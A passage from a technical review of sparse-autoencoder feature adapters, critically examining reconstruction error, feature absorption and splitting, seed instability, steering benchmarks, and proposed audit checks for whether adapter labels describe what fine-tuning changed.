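In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind SAILS, use almost the same training as Chen and colleagues for a different purpose. They train an SAE on a model's activations for maths questions and answers, insert it into a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and train LoRA matrices to reduce the KL divergence between that model's predictions with and without the SAE. They then remove the SAE and keep the LoRA. They claim this transfers reasoning features from the SAE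 into the model.

The untuned model averaged 41.2 per cent on six maths and science tests, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers lowered this to 39.0. The new method reached 48.1 using an SAE trained on the untuned model, while a model trained by reinforcement learning scored 48.2. Training the SAE and the LoRA together cost about a dollar and took around 20 minutes.

It is unclear why the method would improve reasoning. The objective never compares the model's prediction with the correct answer, and once the SAE is removed, the LoRA compensates for an error that is no longer there. Ordinary fine-tuning is a poor control because it differs in both its objective and its lack of an SAE. A better control would keep the objective and replace the SAE's error with random noise of the same size. If scores rose just as much, the improvement could not be credited to the SAE's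 features.

The comparison between layers makes me doubt that reasoning features explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues classed a feature as a reasoning feature if it fired only on the two markers around the model's reasoning, then inserted an SAE at each of 26 layers in turn. The layer with the best result, 49.4 per cent, had no such features, while the layer with the most, five, scored 47.7 per cent. Every layer beat the untuned model by at least four points. Two of the six tests have only 30 questions each, so the differences between layers could easily be due to chance.

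Wang and colleagues still see a link between features and scores. They fitted three overlapping bell curves to the feature counts across layers and three to the scores, and found similar centres, near layers 5, 14.5 and 23 for the counts and 5.6, 15 and 23 for the scores. But dividing layers 2 to 27 into three equal groups gives centres of 5.8, 14.5 and 23.2, so two sets of numbers that were nearly flat across layers would match about as well.

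Even if the method works, its product is an ordinary LoRA in every layer, with no list of features to read.

### What the error contains

If reconstruction error were only noise, an adapter's designer could ignore it once it no longer harmed predictions. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, show that much of it has structure. They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and looked for a fixed matrix $M$ that predicts the error from the activation:

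$$x - \hat{x} \approx M x$$

Across SAEs and layers, the prediction explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error. A similar linear prediction of the error's squared length explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in that length. The SAEs therefore fail in consistent ways. Engels and colleagues infer that an SAE mostly fails to learn some large subspaces. Shrinkage, the tendency of SAEs to make reconstructions too short, can't account for this, because the predicted error points in a rather different direction from the activation.

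Wider SAEs reduce the predictable part of the reconstruction error. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as the SAE grew, provided the number of active latents didn't change. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. A wider SAE should therefore give an adapter labels for some of what the reconstruction misses, but perhaps not all of it.

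The unpredictable part may not consist of ordinary features that a larger SAE would capture. When Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part, the SAE for the unpredictable part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 per cent for the predictable part, and its latents were about 5 points less interpretable. These differences are small and come from a single starting SAE. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

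Researchers have also disagreed about whether the errors are unusually harmful. According to Engels and colleagues, Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors damage predictions more than random changes of the same length. Two later studies made the random changes point along the difference between two real activations, and the SAE errors were no longer more damaging. On that evidence, an SAE's error affects the model about as much as a real difference between two pieces of text would.

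### What adding the error back leaves unlabelled

Error add-back solves the performance problem completely as long as the adapter makes no edits. Errors don't build up across layers either, so an adapter could use a dozen SAEs at once. However, everything the SAE missed remains active and has no label. Chen and colleagues criticize research that traces how features influence one another across layers for a similar reason: adding error terms keeps the model accurate but makes the result less interpretable.

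This affects even a simple edit such as switching a latent off. Suppose the residual stream contains an apology feature at strength 5, but the SAE, which tends to underestimate, sets its latent to 4.5. Setting the latent to zero subtracts 4.5, and adding back the error restores the remaining 0.5. The error may also contain finer details, such as whom the apology is for, that only a wider SAE would capture. Later layers may therefore still have information about the apology even when a log shows the latent at zero. Replacement would have removed the remainder, along with everything else the SAE missed.

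Training can also require a change to something that the SAE missed. Suppose the data rewards less sarcasm, and sarcasm lies along the direction $u = (0, 1)$ with no latent of its own. The SAE has a latent for informal language with direction $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and one for jokes with direction $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The adapter can still produce the edit it needs:

$$-u = 0.75\,d_1 - 1.25\,d_2$$

The log then lists informal language up by 0.75 and jokes down by 1.25. Later layers receive only a reduction in sarcasm, although a reader of the log would expect more casual answers with fewer jokes. Both labels may still accurately describe when their latents fire.

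A sparsity penalty makes another outcome likely. The exact edit has an L1 norm of 2, while lowering jokes by 0.8 has an L1 norm of only 0.8 and gives $(-0.48, -0.64)$. That achieves 64 per cent of the reduction in sarcasm and also makes the text less informal. The list describes this edit correctly, and the answers probably do contain fewer jokes. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that the data favours serious answers, because the adapter lowered jokes only because it had no latent for sarcasm.

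The crosscoder results of Minder and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes what SAEs miss, and the LoRA results of Prasanth K suggest the same more weakly. But neither study trained a feature adapter, so they can't show whether such an adapter's labels would have misled anyone.

A variation on the experiment with planted habits would test this directly. One could take an SAE with a well-understood latent $j$, delete that latent and any near-duplicates, and train an adapter on data that rewards the feature. Deleting the latent moves its contribution into the error:

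$$x - \hat{x}_{\text{without } j} = (x - \hat{x}) + f_j\,d_j$$

A second adapter would be trained on the same data with the complete SAE, and readers who don't know the target would again see one list each. If readers of the reduced SAE's list gave confident wrong answers, that would mean its labels are misleading. If they said they couldn't tell what the model had learned, the gap would be much less dangerous.

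None of the groups whose feature adapters are described above reports such a test. Ferrao and colleagues came closest when they masked style latents, but their preference data had no single known target, and nobody tried to predict the new behaviour from the list.

An auditor can't delete a latent for a concept that nobody has identified, so real data needs a different check. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small dense channel for what sparse features don't capture, and a feature adapter could have one too:

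$$\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}\,(f' - f) + U g$$

The columns of $U$ would be the few directions in which the SAE's error varies most, and $g$ would be a short vector that the adapter computes at each token. A penalty on $g$ would have to push the adapter to use labelled features wherever they can express the edit. The share of the edit that still went through $U$ would then give a rough estimate of how much of the task the labels don't cover.

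## Whether features and their labels are good enough

Even if an SAE captures everything that training changed, the list of changes can mislead, because a latent may not correspond to one concept and its label may not describe what happens when an adapter changes it.

### Latents that do not match concepts

Some latents have no single meaning for a label to state. In Gemma 2 2B, latent 448 at layer 20 favours the tokens "mission", "statement", "impossible" and "Viejo", which suggest a company's mission statement, a film series and a city in California. When Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) strengthened this latent in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, the model kept writing "statement". Someone who read in a log that "missions" had been raised would be unlikely to expect that output.

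Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, labelled every latent in two SAEs of 32,768 latents each and tested each label on 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that don't. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. One label about punctuation and short connecting words scored 0.46. A low score may mean that the latent has several meanings, or only that the labelling model described it badly.

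The opposite problem is feature splitting, where several latents share one concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that one Gemma Scope SAE had one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for tokens starting with an upper-case "L". A classifier using both latents recognised words starting with L better than one using a single latent. In cases like this, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.05 to 0.1.

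Chanin's team consider such splits fairly harmless, because both latents are easy to identify. The splits cause more trouble in a ranked list of changes. Ten similar latents raised by 0.1 each can together move the stream further than one latent raised by 0.3, but all ten rank below it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a related problem in steering, where picking only the latents with the highest statistical scores doesn't give the best results. Latents whose directions closely resemble that of a trained classifier for the concept tend to steer about equally well. Grouping latents with similar directions before ranking them would make an adapter's list more reliable.

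Absorption is harder to notice. Latent 6510 in a layer-3 Gemma Scope SAE appears to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", supplies the first-letter information instead. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by removing the "starts with S" component from latent 1085's direction. Switching the latent off then no longer affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

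When two features occur together, sparsity penalties favor a single latent that combines them over a separate latent for each. Suppose "starts with S" is the direction $(1, 0)$ and "short" is $(0, 1)$, so the activation for the word "short" is $(1, 1)$. Two latents, one for each feature, reconstruct it with values of 1 and 1, which gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent with the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ reconstructs it equally well with a value of 1.41, so the penalty is lower and only one latent is active.

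A similar pair of latents could easily mislead someone reading an adapter. Suppose an SAE has a general refusal latent and a latent for declining to give medical advice, and the medical latent has absorbed the refusal direction. Halving the general latent would leave medical refusals unchanged, but a reader could conclude from the list that the model now refuses less often everywhere. Raising the medical latent on other topics could make the model refuse more in general. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs, so choosing a larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem.

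### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different latents if their weights start from different random values. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared only 30 per cent of their latents. Two smaller SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent. Even across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one.

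A latent can have a good label even if another run wouldn't find the same latent. One Pythia latent, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a label that scored 0.87, but the latent matched with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report better agreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2's residual stream and found that an average latent had about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. Their test was easier to pass because only the decoder directions had to match. Their SAEs were also smaller than the Llama ones, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. The SAE in the 2B feature adapter has 65,536 latents, so its features may be less stable than the GPT-2 results suggest.

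The latents that almost never reappeared in the GPT-2 study also mattered less. Gerasimov's team switched off four times as many of these as stable latents, because they fire less often, and this still damaged reconstructions and predictions much less. Their labels mostly described the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of them, compared with 11.3 per cent of the stable latents' labels, and mentions of capitals and punctuation were also common.

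This matters for the claim that preference training rewards style, because Ferrao and colleagues count punctuation, capitals and spacing as style. If Gemma Scope's SAEs resemble the GPT-2 ones, some of the latents behind that claim are among the least likely to reappear in another SAE. The claim could still hold with a different SAE, since the unstable latents from different runs tend to span similar subspaces. Two adapters might then make much the same edit using different latents. But the effective dimension of these subspaces is about 60 per cent of the residual stream's, so a shared subspace is of little help in predicting which edit an adapter will make.

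Comparing Gemma Scope's SAEs with one another can't fully test their stability. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed, so some of the agreement between them may come from the shared seed.

### What activates a latent and what it does

To compare what activates a latent with its effect on the output, Arad and colleagues apply the model's final normalisation to each latent's decoder direction, multiply the result by the output matrix, and take the 20 tokens with the highest resulting values. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20.

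For the output score, they run the model on the words "In my experience," and raise the latent by ten times the largest activation present. They then take the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, with probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and compute

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p.$$

The score is close to 1 if steering makes one of the favoured tokens almost certain to come next.

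Latent 9508 at layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 because it fires on "primary", but an output score of only 0.000005. Raising it moderately has no obvious effect, and raising it a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Latent 8827 at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it makes the model continue "She saw" with a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

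These two latents are typical of their layers. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents rarely scored high on both.

Both adapters that Ferrao and colleagues trained act in the first half of their models, where labels are a poor guide to output. *DSPA* cites these results as a reason to edit a later layer. However, a latent with a near-zero output score may still have an effect, because the score measures only whether the model produces particular tokens. It can miss a latent that makes answers longer or better organised.

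The gap matters more for a trained adapter than for a description of a model's activity. A label describes what a latent responds to, which is mainly what someone describing activity wants to know, but someone reading an adapter wants to know what raising the latent does. Training also selects latents by their effect on the loss, not by their labels, so the labels can look irrelevant even if most of them are right.

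An adapter can choose mostly latents whose labels seem unrelated to its task, even when most of the relevant labels are accurate. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of an SAE's 65,536 latents have labels that mention apologies, and raising 90 of them makes the model apologise more. Suppose 1 per cent of the other latents, or about 654, have the same effect although their labels mention something else. An adapter that picks latents by this effect alone would choose from 744, and only 90 of those, or 12 per cent, have a label that mentions apologies. This may be one reason why labels about legal proceedings and mathematical notation topped the 2B adapter's list for a question about Broadway actors.

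Adapters also change latents much less than steering experiments do. *Steering LLMs?* sets single latents to values between 100 and 575, while the most amplified latents listed for the 2B adapter rose by only 0.2 to 0.5. The models and layers differ, and the adapter's values may be averages, but the gap is so large that steering a latent alone may be a poor guide to what it does in an adapter's combined edit.

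### How well labelled latents steer

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents produce what their labels describe. They took 500 concepts from Gemma Scope's labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in the 9B model, and tried to make the instruction-tuned models include each concept in their answers. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

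The table shows the results for the 9B model and those of Arad and colleagues, who repeated the SAE test and then kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
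| SAE latents, AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same with an output-score filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Asking the model for the concept worked far better than any other method. Prompting has an advantage here because instruction tuning trains a model to do what it is asked, but the low SAE scores still matter for adapters. The concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, so the test directly measures how well a label predicts the effect of raising its latent. SAEs also did poorly at detecting concepts in text, where the difference of average activations did best. That method, like LoRA and ReFT-r1, learned from labelled examples, with 144 per concept in the main experiments.

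Arad and colleagues report that filtering by output score improves SAE steering two- to threefold, but this compares their filtered results with AxBench's original SAE scores. Over their own unfiltered run, the improvement is 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge may explain why their unfiltered scores were higher than AxBench's. The filter also removes concepts whose latents fail it, while the other methods' averages cover every concept, so filtered SAE steering nearly matches LoRA partly because it leaves out hard cases.

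Removing weak latents makes sense for steering, where a person can choose others instead. Someone reading a finished adapter can't change which latents it uses, so the designer could let the adapter change only latents with a high output score, or show the score beside each label.

*Steering LLMs?* improves the labels. It uses the tags that writers gave their Stack Exchange posts, and looks for latents that are active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others. After dropping latents with very low output scores, it keeps the 50 best matches and tunes the steering strength separately for each. Steering with these latents comes close to LoRA's AxBench score but remains below prompting. So some latents have labels that predict their effects well. However, the method chooses its concepts to suit the best latents, and an adapter may rely on thousands of other latents.

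SAEs have also done badly in other practical tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reviews critical work on SAEs, including 2025 results from Google DeepMind in which they did worse than expected on downstream tasks. It also cites *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of classifiers built on a few latents, as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly across tasks.

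### Trained SAEs against random ones

Standard tests may not show whether an SAE has learned meaningful features. Korznikov and colleagues first tried SAEs on artificial data whose true features were 3,200 random directions, some far more common than others. Each vector had 100 coordinates and combined about 20 of these directions. All four SAE designs explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them, including the JumpReLU design that Gemma Scope uses, recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, while a TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent.

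The test is harsher than real conditions in one respect, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions is much more crowded than 73 in Gemma's 2,304. But the SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, and an auditor looking for a rare trigger phrase in the training data would need the rarer ones they missed.

The researchers used tests from the benchmark suite SAEBench (Karvonen et al., 2025) to compare ordinary SAEs with versions that had some of their random starting values held fixed, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one test, a classifier must recognise a concept, such as a text's language or sentiment, from a single latent. An SAE with entirely random, frozen decoder directions scored 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

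The headline comparisons look even worse for trained SAEs, which score 0.90 against the best baseline's 0.87 for labels, and 0.72 against 0.73 for editing facts such as which country Paris is in. But that baseline, called "Soft-Frozen", is only partly random, because its decoder directions can change during training as long as they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. A direction at 0.8 can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its start, which leaves plenty of room for learning. The baseline with fully frozen decoder directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on fact editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. Training therefore does improve the directions, though less than one would hope.

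The fact-editing test resembles a feature adapter because it trains a mask to choose which latents to change. A trained selection can get useful results even from random directions, so an adapter's success at lowering its loss is weak evidence that its SAE has found the model's real features. Good label scores are also weak evidence, since Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that SAEs can produce plausible labels even for a transformer with random weights (cited by Gerasimov and colleagues). Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

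### Using a base model's SAE on its chat version

Most Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on the base versions of Gemma 2, but researchers often apply them to the instruction-tuned versions. Ferrao and colleagues did this, as did Wu and colleagues in AxBench, so the mismatch may explain some of the low steering scores.

Instruction tuning can make a latent fire on text that its label doesn't cover. The latent's decoder direction stays the same, but the later layers have new weights and may respond to it differently. The dictionary may also lack concepts that matter mainly in chat, such as false claims by the user, for which Minder and colleagues found latents with a crosscoder. Preference training probably affects such concepts more than most.

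How serious this problem is for Gemma 2 has to be measured. After CLIP was fine-tuned, its original SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately than a constant would, but a chat model may stay much closer to its base. Anyone planning an adapter can run the same conversations through the base and chat models, compare the SAE's reconstruction errors, and retest the labels on the chat model's activations.

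*DSPA* reduces the mismatch by training the Gemma Scope SAEs further on chat data. This makes the public labels unreliable, as with the latent that changed from hedging to harmful activities, so someone has to relabel the latents. Gemma Scope 2, released in late 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, includes SAEs for the chat versions, which removes the need for the further training. An adapter can still create a new mismatch by changing the text that the model goes on to read. Few of the passages used to write the labels probably looked like the 2B adapter's answers, which had no spaces, so the labels also need testing on the adapted model's own answers.

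### Checks for an adapter's labels

The most direct check is to predict what an ablation will do. A reader picks a group of latents, such as those labelled as apologies, and writes down how the answers will change when the adapter stops editing them. Someone who doesn't know which group was chosen then compares answers from the full and reduced adapters. The reader's predictions should beat those made from shuffled labels, and the effect should differ from that of removing other edits of the same total size. Ferrao and colleagues measured how the preference loss changed without certain groups of latents and, for style latents, how answer quality changed too. Those results show that a group matters, but testing its labels also requires predictions made beforehand. Groups suit this test better than single latents, whose effects may be too small to notice.

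The interpretation of an adapter should also hold when a different SAE is used. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 processor to train each of their SAEs, and those for Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents, so it is practical to train a second SAE with a new seed or a different width. One can then train an adapter with each SAE on the same data and compare the adapters' residual edits on the same text, followed by the summaries that readers write from each adapter's feature list. If the edits agree but the summaries don't, the labels are wrong. If both differ, the data allows several solutions, and neither list fully describes what the data rewards. SAEs of different widths have to be compared by their summaries rather than by individual latents, because the wider SAE splits concepts more finely.

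Neither check shows whether a reader can discover something unknown in the data, which is the purpose of an audit. Testing that requires a planted change, as in Khoriaty's plan to reverse the preferences for one kind of behaviour. To measure how well readers do, a researcher could prepare ten datasets, each with a different behaviour reversed, and train an adapter on each. If a reader were given the ten lists and the ten possible behaviours and guessed independently at random for each list, they would get one right on average, and four or more only about 1.3 per cent of the time. The researcher should also include some adapters trained on unaltered data and allow "no change" as an answer, to measure how often readers find a pattern that isn't there. At least a few of the behaviours should be rare, because the artificial-data results suggest that SAEs miss rare features most often.
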